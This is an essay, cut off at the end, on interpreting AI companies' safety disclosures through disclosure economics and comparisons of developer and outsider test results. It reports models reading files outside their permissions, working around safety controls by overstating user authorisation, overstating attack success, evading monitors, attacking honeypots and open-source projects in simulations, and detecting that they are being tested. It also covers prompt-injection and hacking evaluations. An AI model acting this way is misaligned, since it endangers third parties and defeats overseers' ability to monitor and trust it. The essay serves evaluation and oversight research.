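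A longer card does not necessarily let a reader check more. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only biology tests in use whose results outsiders can clearly interpret, because sample questions are usually available. For the other tests, including the trials and expert exercises that come closest to real misuse, companies publish too little to show what the model achieved.

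Anthropic also says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold when it has already put strong safeguards in place. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a product, but it is less helpful to assessment writers, who also need to know what the model could do without those safeguards.

### Incidents inside the company

Anthropic's September card also describes an incident from outside testing, in which a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident's severity as low and reported it "for transparency". It also disclosed that its monitoring had caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised.

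Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, since it could have left most of it out without anyone noticing. But the company set the severity rating itself, and the card's summary gives a percentage without the total number of completions. A rate of 0.01% would mean 100 cases in a million completions but 100,000 in a billion. Assessors would need the number of cases and a few full descriptions to judge whether the cases were trivial.

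*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, warns of pressure to omit a near miss because it did no damage, even if it revealed an important weakness. The proposal calls for the evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and suggests they state whether any redactions affect their conclusions.

### The November 2025 espionage report

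Developers also publish threat reports about customers who misuse their models. The best known is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025. Anthropic said it had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. They presented the work to the model as defensive testing for a security firm. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

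According to the report, Claude often overstated its success, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. These details weakened the report's headline claim.

Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers quickly complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the internet addresses, file signatures and similar traces that security companies normally release so that other organisations can search their own networks for the same attacker. Anthropic also named no victims, printed none of the attackers' full prompts and did not set out its evidence for blaming a Chinese group. It did not explain how it had calculated the 80–90%, which could refer to commands, hours or stages of the attack. A day after publication, it corrected its announcement to say that the AI had made thousands of requests, often several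 per second, rather than thousands per second.

Withholding some details is defensible, because victims usually want privacy and investigators may not want an attacker to learn what they know. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But a short explanation of the 80–90% figure seems unlikely to have endangered anyone.

Independent confirmation was scarce. In the weeks after publication, no victim came forward by name and no government published its own technical account, while China denied involvement. An Anthropic executive testified about the campaign to a committee of the US Congress in December, but this evidence came from the same source. Later tests made the claim more plausible. In the Astra card, Irregular reported that the model had solved nine of ten long offensive hacking tasks at least once. This is evidence that a much newer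 model can carry out such operations, but it does not confirm what happened in September 2025. The campaign was probably real, since Anthropic had little to gain from inventing an attack that made its product look dangerous and its safeguards weak, but the degree of automation is one company's estimate.

### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on the press, so they may be a weaker check on companies' own accounts than they seem. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event. Most of these reports are news articles. The OECD's monitor uses software to search the world's news for AI incidents and hazards. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's tracker sorts entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and harm, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

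This method works fairly well for events with visible victims, such as fraud with a cloned voice or a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. But it makes trends hard to interpret. The number of entries can rise because AI does more harm, more people use it, or journalists take more interest in it. Some developers must now report serious incidents to officials by law, but that does not put the reports in a public database.

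The espionage campaign shows how a database can make evidence look stronger than it is. Dozens of news outlets covered the campaign, but nearly all of their articles are based on a single document that Anthropic wrote. A database entry that links to these articles appears to have many sources. An assessment that cites the database, or counts the articles, still relies on the company's account.

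## What can be inferred from selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others, partly because of what they show. Readers of a system card know that the developer may have left something out, and can take that into account. Economists have studied selective disclosure since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen and stock markets in mind, but their models need little change to fit a developer that has a test score and an audience that wants to know it.

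### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose box could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague or stay silent, but cannot lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the box has no label, the buyer assumes it is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

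The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and at first nobody publishes. Readers assume that each developer has the average score, 0.5. Developers scoring above 0.5 gain by publishing, which leaves a silent group with an average of 0.25. Those above 0.25 then publish too, and so on, until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling.

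Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as possible, so the salesman reveals everything.

This conclusion assumes that readers can check whatever a company publishes, that publishing costs nothing, that readers know the company has the information, and that they draw the right inference from silence. Grossman argued that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing when all four assumptions hold, but urged "extreme caution" because the result fails when disclosure is costly. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a system card can do.

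Grossman also noted in a footnote that buyers can ask for specific facts only if they know what to ask. An assessment's writers can ask a company for its virology score, for example, but they wouldn't know to ask about a danger that only the company's staff have noticed.

### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia published a model in which disclosure has a cost to the company, for example because competitors learn from it. Smith sets out the calculation in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. A company publishes only if its result, minus the cost, is higher than the result readers would assume if it published nothing. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and companies withhold scores below T, readers assume that a company that publishes nothing scored T/2. A company scoring exactly T does equally well by publishing or withholding, so T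 − c = T/2, where c is the cost in the same units as the score, and therefore T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, companies scoring below 0.2 publish nothing and the published scores average 0.6. With a cost of 0.5 or more, no company publishes.

In this model, readers can still infer from a company's silence that its score is below the threshold, but they can no longer tell how far below.

Disclosure can hurt AI developers in several ways besides helping competitors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, a pattern already seen in cyber insurance. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any. Those that do get little credit and may attract criticism, because so few others do the same.

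How much harm disclosure would do depends heavily on the information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that general information about risks need not undermine security. Silence about something a company could disclose with little harm, such as whether it ran a well-known test, is therefore more suspicious than silence about a method of attack.

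*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that companies may disclose everything, even when disclosure is costly, if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Silence then looks so alarming that even a company with poor results would rather pay the cost and publish them.

### When nobody knows whether evidence exists

Milgrom suggested, but did not work out, a model in which the buyer does not know how much data the salesman has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but would not change the company's later earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the managers have a forecast. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

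For AI, suppose again that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but that each developer has a score only with probability p. Readers know p but not which developers have scores, and a developer without a score cannot prove that it has none. Developers want to appear as safe as possible, so they publish any score above some threshold t.

The silent developers are a mixture. A share 1−p of all developers have no evidence, and their true average is 0.5. A further share pt have a score below t, with an average of t/2. The average for the whole silent group is therefore

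((1−p)/2 + pt²/2) / ((1−p) + pt).

Readers will assume this average for anyone who stays silent. A developer whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so the average must equal t. Multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1−p)t − (1−p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1−p) − (1−p)) / p.

If three-quarters of developers have evidence, t is 1/3. Half of all developers are then silent, half of them because they have no evidence and half because they are withholding a score below 1/3. The published scores average 0.67, although the true average is 0.5. The table shows how these results change with p.

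| Chance that a developer has evidence | Lowest score published | Developers who stay silent | Silent developers hiding a score | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% | 0.72 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% | 0.58 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 0.55 |

Published scores are most skewed toward good results in the top row, where testing is rare and few of the developers that publish nothing are hiding a score. Because readers have little reason to suspect these silent developers, even those with fairly average scores can withhold them. When nearly all developers test, readers are so suspicious of missing scores that developers withhold only the worst ones.

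Readers can still estimate the industry average correctly when developers disclose selectively. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 75% of developers have a score they could publish, and those scoring below 0.33 withhold it. Half of all developers then publish, with an average score of 0.67, and the rest average 0.33. A reader who assigns those values to the two groups will get the correct overall average of 0.5. Using only the published scores would overestimate the industry average, and assuming that every silent developer scored zero would underestimate it.

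The uncertainty in Dye's model is common in AI. In August 2026, the Cato Institute's Londoño criticised the White House's voluntary testing framework because only the companies being evaluated know what the tests cover, and nobody publishes the results. An outsider who hears nothing about a model under this framework cannot tell whether it did badly, did well or was never tested.

### What the audience rewards

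The direction of the bias depends on what the audience rewards. So far the developer has wanted to look safe. Now suppose that the score measures hacking ability and the audience is customers who want the most capable model. By the same calculation, developers publish scores above 1/3, so a reader who averages them will estimate hacking ability at 0.67 instead of 0.5. If the audience for the same models is a worried regulator, developers publish scores below 2/3, and the published average is 0.33.

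*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* graded 13 companies and found that they disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. The index suggests that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could bring lawsuits. It did not test this explanation, but disclosure theory would predict the same pattern.

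A company can also test several versions of a model and report only the best score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If the variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high. Meta's variants presumably did differ in quality, so some of any gain would have been real, but a reader who sees only the best score can't tell how much.

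Developers might sometimes gain by making a danger look worse. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, each of two competing laboratories has private warning evidence and decides whether to show it to the other. If a laboratory selects its most alarming evidence, its rival may trust it less, suspecting an attempt to slow the rival down. The warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the danger itself.

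Many published results reach customers, regulators and rivals at once. A high score on a hacking test can win contracts from security companies and also bring demands for restrictions. An assessor can't tell from theory which effect is stronger, and has to compare companies' results with those of outside testers.

### "No dangerous capability found"

A developer may publish every result it has and still mislead readers if its test is weak. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The developer runs a test that detects the capability in 60% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. The developer then reports that it found no dangerous capability.

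Among 1,000 such models, the test would miss 120 of the 300 that have the capability and correctly clear 665 of the 700 that don't. Of the 785 clean results, 120 would be wrong, so a model with a clean result would still have a 15% chance of having the capability. If the test caught 90% of capable models, it would miss only 30, and that chance would fall to 4%.

Two tests with different catch rates would allow a developer to write the same sentence in its system card. The catch rate is how often a test detects a capability in models that have it. Developers seldom publish this rate, and it is hard to measure because they would need some models that they already knew to have the capability. The rate also depends on how well the testers elicit the capability.

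A model's refusals can also make an evaluation less likely to detect a dangerous capability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* reviewed disclosures from leading developers and found that the developers rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and that their results were often too vague to inform policy.

Selective disclosure makes a clean result even weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. Suppose the developer runs the 60% test twice and publishes a clean result if either run finds nothing. If the runs are independent, 192 of the 300 capable models will pass at least once, as will 698 of the others. The chance that a model with a published clean result has the capability rises from 15% to 22%, but a reader who doesn't know about the other run would still calculate 15%.

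A duty to publish everything would not fully solve this. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who must report the full results of an investigation but can choose how to investigate. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can secure convictions in 60% of cases with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and some of the innocent. A developer could similarly choose a test that misses most of the models that are dangerous. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but readers of a system card often know less about how a test was designed.

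A test's accuracy may also affect which companies agree to take it. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a regulator charges AI providers a fee and tests them before they enter a market. Providers weigh the fee against their chance of passing and the size of the market, so a well-designed test can keep non-compliant providers from applying. The 30% starting estimate would then be too high for the companies that applied, but only if companies believed the test was accurate.

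### Where real companies depart from the models

Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found many negative surprises, which the classic models rule out. They explain these surprises by assuming that the cost of disclosure varies from company to company and that outsiders can't observe it. Verrecchia's theory is the special case in which every company has the same cost, and Dye's is the one in which the cost is either zero or infinite. An infinite cost represents a company that has no evidence to disclose.

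Smith gives other reasons to disclose bad news, including building a reputation for candour and avoiding lawsuits over silence. Both probably influence AI developers. Anthropic's account of a model reading files it shouldn't have been able to reach may have made the company look more honest, even though it didn't make the model look safer.

Companies may also withhold favourable results that would encourage competitors, as Smith explains. A developer that found a much cheaper way to train models, for example, might not tell even investors who would welcome the news. Companies can therefore understate their capabilities in public even where customers reward greater capability.

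Developers also decide whether to collect the evidence at all. In Dye's model with p at 75%, a developer that has never run the test is rated at 0.33, the average for all silent developers. One that tests in private and publishes only when it helps can expect to average 0.56. The freedom to hide bad results makes testing more attractive, so removing that freedom without also requiring tests would weaken the incentive to test. In practice, the risk of liability discourages testing, because a company that never tested has no damaging document for a court to find.

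Readers may not draw the right inferences either. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, let people choose whether to delegate tasks to AI systems of varying quality. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped participants avoid bad systems, though less so when most systems were bad. Participants who saw everything still delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experimenters decided what to disclose, so the study doesn't show whether people are suspicious enough of a developer that chooses to stay silent. But it suggests that the perfectly rational readers the theory assumes are rare, although assessment writers should do better than ordinary users.

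### How to read silence

An assessor should first estimate how likely the developer is to have the evidence. If a company reported a virology score for three consecutive models but not for the next, it probably has the missing score, and the omission is more informative than silence from a company that has never mentioned the test. The omission may have an innocent explanation, such as the test having become too easy, but the assessor should ask for it.

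Withholding information is a worse sign when the developer would lose less by publishing it. Withholding the total number of incidents, for example, is a worse sign than withholding the details of an unfixed flaw. Other companies' practices also matter. Where almost no company publishes, one that doesn't is close to average, and treating it as a suspect would be unfair and probably wrong.

Milgrom's paper contains a rule that is useful when a developer publishes only some of its results. If a buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows the best ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An assessor can apply this rule to a system card that reports five safety tests out of perhaps twenty, provided that the scores are comparable and the company was free to choose which ones to report.

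Assessors can also ask whether evidence exists without asking to see it. Dye's later *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that companies withhold less information when investors are more likely to know whether the companies have any. In the example with p at 75%, suppose readers have a 50% chance of finding out whether a silent developer has a score. The threshold for publishing then falls from 0.33 to 0.23, and the share of developers hiding a score falls from 25% to 17%.

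Two proposals would make selective disclosure easier to interpret. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes letting researchers register that a restricted result exists, and why they are restricting it, before they can safely release it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes an option that would let a developer block an outside team's findings but still require the developer to publish the assessment's purpose and dates. Neither notice would reveal anything about the results, but readers could distinguish a developer that withheld results from one that never ran the test.

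Assessors should state how many developers published a result and how many did not, rather than giving only the average of the published scores. For a clean result with no catch rate, they can give a range based on plausible rates, such as 4% to 15% in the example above, and state the assumptions behind it.

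## Whether company evidence overstates or understates risk

Critics disagree about whether company evidence overstates or understates risk. Some think international assessments understate the risks of AI because developers test their models weakly, leave out bad results and keep their strongest models in-house. Others think assessments overstate the risks because developers profit from alarm. Disclosure theory allows for both, depending on whom the developer wants to impress. Comparing what developers report with what outsiders find is a better way to settle the question.

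The disagreement is partly about what "risk" means. Safety engineers define it by the probability and severity of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues use that definition for frontier AI. Both depend on a model's capabilities, but also on its users' intentions, their targets' defences and the developer's safeguards. A company could exaggerate both its model's capabilities, which would make the risk look higher, and its safeguards, which would make the risk look lower.

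### Weak tests, missing results and hidden models

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that companies' tests for dangerous capabilities failed to bring out much of what their models could do, and that companies published too little for outsiders to tell how much the tests had missed. The UN panel complained in July 2026 that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues pointed to internal systems more capable than any available to the public. These are separate claims, and some are much better supported than others.

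If developers test weakly, outsiders who test the same model should get higher scores. But on the virology test, SecureBio's score for GPT-6 Astra was slightly below OpenAI's, even though SecureBio ran its tests with OpenAI's safety classifiers switched off to get the most out of the model. SecureBio also found no general jump in biology capability that OpenAI had missed. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 65.9% on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, against 66.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

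A developer that wants a high score is better placed than anyone else to get one, and in an older case the developer's score was much higher than the outsiders'. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the test, found in April 2025 that the released model solved about 10%. OpenAI had probably given o3 more computing time, the released version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and Epoch AI used a larger and newer set of problems.

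Outsiders' tests can be weak too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version may well be better, but two sets of ten attempts by the same model would differ by this much about a quarter of the time. A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's could easily arise by chance too, even if neither tested badly.

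Companies publish some bad results. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. It also published several outside findings that made the model look worse. Companies almost certainly omit other bad results, but published documents can't show how many. In the one case where outsiders described both the public and private versions of a company's conclusion, Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was vaguer and more reassuring than the private one, though not false.

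Companies do keep stronger models inside, but recently not for long. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its August warning that the model might be "Critical" at hacking. AISI tested the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, a few days before its November launch and published the results two weeks after the launch. A delay of weeks matters a great deal to a company defending its network, but an annual assessment is affected more by its own timetable. Bengio and colleagues stopped taking evidence in December 2025, months before any model had completed The Last Ones, so their report would have understated the hacking ability of late-2026 models even if every company had published everything immediately.

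### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Some prominent critics argue that companies overstate the risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in its own favour. A month later, during the debate over Anthropic's espionage report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that companies were using "dubious studies" to bring in rules that would wipe out open-source models. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, suspects that alarming claims are good marketing.

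Garrity has tried to check one such claim. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic said at launch that it had already found thousands of serious flaws. Garrity was surprised by how little evidence accompanied the claim, and has since counted the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic's records listed 37,966 findings. Only 7,349 had a public entry, and Anthropic had marked 217 of those as fixed. In the previous two months, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

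The 37,966 findings are vulnerability candidates that a model generated, and most have not been checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that external reviewers had checked 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009, which gives Anthropic's 94.2% "true positive rate". Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) blames the backlog on a shortage of people to check the findings. Nobody knows how many of the other 31,590 are real, but the share will be lower than 94.2% if the reviewers started with the most convincing candidates.

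Garrity doubts the 94.2% figure because Anthropic has withdrawn 419 findings and marked more than 1,600 as duplicates. The duplicates are weak evidence against it, since a duplicate is usually a genuine flaw that somebody else also reported. A better reason for doubt is that, on the dashboard, the number of reviewed candidates rose by 1,368 between 26 August and 2 November, while the number confirmed as valid rose by 1,433. At least 65 confirmations must therefore have come from candidates already counted as reviewed, or from a change in the counting method. There may be a good explanation, but outsiders can't find it in the totals.

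In *Glasswing*, the German writer Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that part of the criticism holds, while part relies on a reading the figures don't support. Cornelißen pointed out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own software and quietly repairs it, the dashboard doesn't record it. The dashboard probably undercounts Anthropic's successes even in open-source software. Garrity traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, twice the number that Anthropic had marked as fixed, and software projects usually publish such an entry when a repair is ready or nearly ready. The trade press was less careful, and a summary of Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, stated that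 the project had led to only 217 fixes.

Garrity's strongest evidence comes from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had not yet decided on nine. This is far from 94.2%, but the two rates describe different stages of the work because the new service leaves more of the checking to the maintainers, and curl is a single project.

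Garrity's figures are good evidence that Anthropic's headline totals were much larger than the confirmed benefit, but they are weak evidence of how much harm Mythos could do in the wrong hands. The number of fixes depends mostly on how fast busy maintainers can work. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, but one would also hope to see few attacks when defenders find the flaws first. An attacker with the same model would not report the flaws it found.

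### The UK test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

A claim that a model has reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability is a warning, but it is also good advertising. OpenAI made this claim for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the company had exaggerated to impress customers, a government tester using its own methods should have found weaker hacking ability.

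AISI found about as much as OpenAI had claimed. It tested the models on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest test of this kind. Earlier networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one had none. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs without human help, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be as low as about 78%.

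Several conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls, but no team watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but less to search. The models had no internet access, which probably made the task harder.

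AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating. A model qualifies as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The UK test is evidence of the second ability. It also helps explain how Astra could break into a hardened browser for OpenAI but never succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Irregular's result is mainly evidence against the first ability, and either one is enough for the rating. The setup error weakens the UK evidence somewhat, because a target is less hardened when the attacker starts inside it.

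Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of the new test, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year. It had no product to sell, yet it underestimated the models, while OpenAI's rating held up. That rating can still be an advertisement, because the test is evidence only that OpenAI did not need to exaggerate.

OpenAI also passed up easy chances to make Astra look stronger. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated by Astra's existing knowledge of old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. Astra's measured improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol also varied by test. It solved ten times as many challenges as Sol on OpenAI's private Sandbox Bench, two and a half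 times as many on Irregular's FrontierCyber, and about 1.4 times as many on SRE-Bench, which tests the analysis of compiled programs. OpenAI published all three comparisons, although publishing only the first would have made Astra's progress look greater.

Outside tests can also be hard to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top category, Elite. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels probably don't match what is difficult for a model. Astra's success rate was twice Sol's on Medium challenges but more than four times Sol's on Easy ones, so an assessment that quoted only one category could make the improvement look much smaller or larger.

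### Whether alarm burdens rivals

Sacks and LeCun's argument is about motive, which test scores cannot show. But the burden of publishing an alarming result falls at first mostly on the company. After deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, monitored all of the model's tool use and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. It extended the monitoring to customers, which it said took significant computing power. It also restricts the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users.

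Still, a large company can bear such costs more easily than a small one. A developer of open-weight models can't copy the monitoring at all, because people run those models on their own machines. A law based on OpenAI's safeguards would therefore favor OpenAI, which makes the motive plausible and LeCun's worry about open models reasonable. But neither Sacks nor LeCun offered a comparison of results to show that a company had changed a finding to get such a law. When an outsider did check an alarming claim, on Zero Energy, it held up.

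### Contrived tests

The best argument that assessments overstate risk is probably that the tests are artificial. AISI acknowledged earlier this year that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* included the same warning in its report on an earlier OpenAI model. Success on these networks is evidence of capability, but it does not show whether defenders would have caught the attack. A reader who treats it as a forecast of successful attacks will overestimate the risk.

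An artificial test can also understate risk. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test allowed them to show.

Tests of a model's behaviour are even harder to interpret. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company built a test in which Astra faced extremely difficult hacking problems and could cheat by attacking another part of the test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these "honeypots" 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. In a separate simulation of OpenAI's own coding work, Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

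AISI also tested Astra in a simulation of a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust and then offering them malicious code. Everything was simulated, so no one was harmed.

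On the same question, OpenAI's honeypot test gave a rate of zero and AISI's test gave a rate of 12%. OpenAI had trained Astra not to cheat or take unauthorised actions in other tasks, and its honeypot may have resembled those tasks more closely than AISI's scenario did. AISI's rate also fell thirtyfold, to 2 attacks in 500, when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. A company could honestly choose either version of the test, and an assessment would receive a very different number depending on the choice.

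Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted its flaws. If the model attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the 12% figure overstates the danger. But the same suspicion could make a model behave better than usual, in which case a clean result understates the danger. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had three days with Astra and found that the model mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo saw very little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, given the short time and the model's suspicions. Critics are right that contrived tests mislead, but they wrongly assume that the tests always exaggerate the danger.

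### Safeguards and the pattern across cases

OpenAI's card also lets readers compare the company's own safeguard tests with those of Gray Swan, a security company that worked with OpenAI. Both tested resistance to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. On OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of 18. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own collection to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction by a factor of about three.

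The difference in the number of attempts explains only part of the gap. Fifteen independent attempts at OpenAI's failure rate would give an attacker about a 3% chance of success, well below Gray Swan's 8.5%. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red in its internal test. A model does best against the kind of attack it was trained against. Both results show progress, but a customer would care more about Gray Swan's, because real attackers won't limit themselves to the methods used in training.

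The table puts these cases together. Only the first two used the same benchmark on both sides.

| Model and subject | Developer's result | Outsiders' result | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | Epoch AI: about 10% | Computing time, model version, set of problems |
| GPT-6 Astra, virology | About 60% without refusals | SecureBio: 57.8% | Model version or chance |
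| GPT-6 Astra, hardened software | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular: none on fully hardened targets | Different targets, perhaps different definitions |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, network attack | Rated Critical | AISI: 12 successes in 12 runs | No clear gap |
| Mythos and later models, software flaws | 94.2% of reviewed findings valid | curl: 19 of 34 reports rejected | Different amounts of checking beforehand |
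| GPT-6 Astra, staying within its task | No attacks on honeypots | AISI: attacks in 60 of 499 runs | Different temptations and instructions |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection | 0.21% of attacks succeed | Gray Swan: 8.5% chance of success in 15 attempts | More attempts, less familiar attacks |

Whether company evidence overstates or understates risk seems to depend on what each test measures. In the first five rows, which cover capabilities, the developer's claim was about as strong as the outsiders' or stronger. In the last two, which cover the model's behaviour and safeguards, the developer's result was more reassuring. One would expect this pattern from companies that want to sell products that are both powerful and safe. It would mean that assessments relying on company figures might slightly overstate what released models can do and understate how often protections fail.

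Seven cases are far too few to establish this, and they are not a random sample. Six concern OpenAI, and five of those concern two closely related models. OpenAI gave the outside testers early access in several cases and published four of the outside results in its own system card. A company that allows such tests and publishes bad results is probably more candid than one that does neither, so the gap between claims and reality may be wider at other companies. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for most models because they lack the access.

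No row compares a developer's estimate of actual harm with an outsider's. The two exploited flaws in VulnCheck's review come closest, but they are evidence about a project to help defenders. Estimating the likelihood of harm requires knowing how many people try to misuse a model, how often they get past its safeguards and how often the attack then works. Developers have some of this information in their usage records. The available comparisons don't show whether assessments overstate or understate the likelihood of harm.

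### What cautious wording can correct

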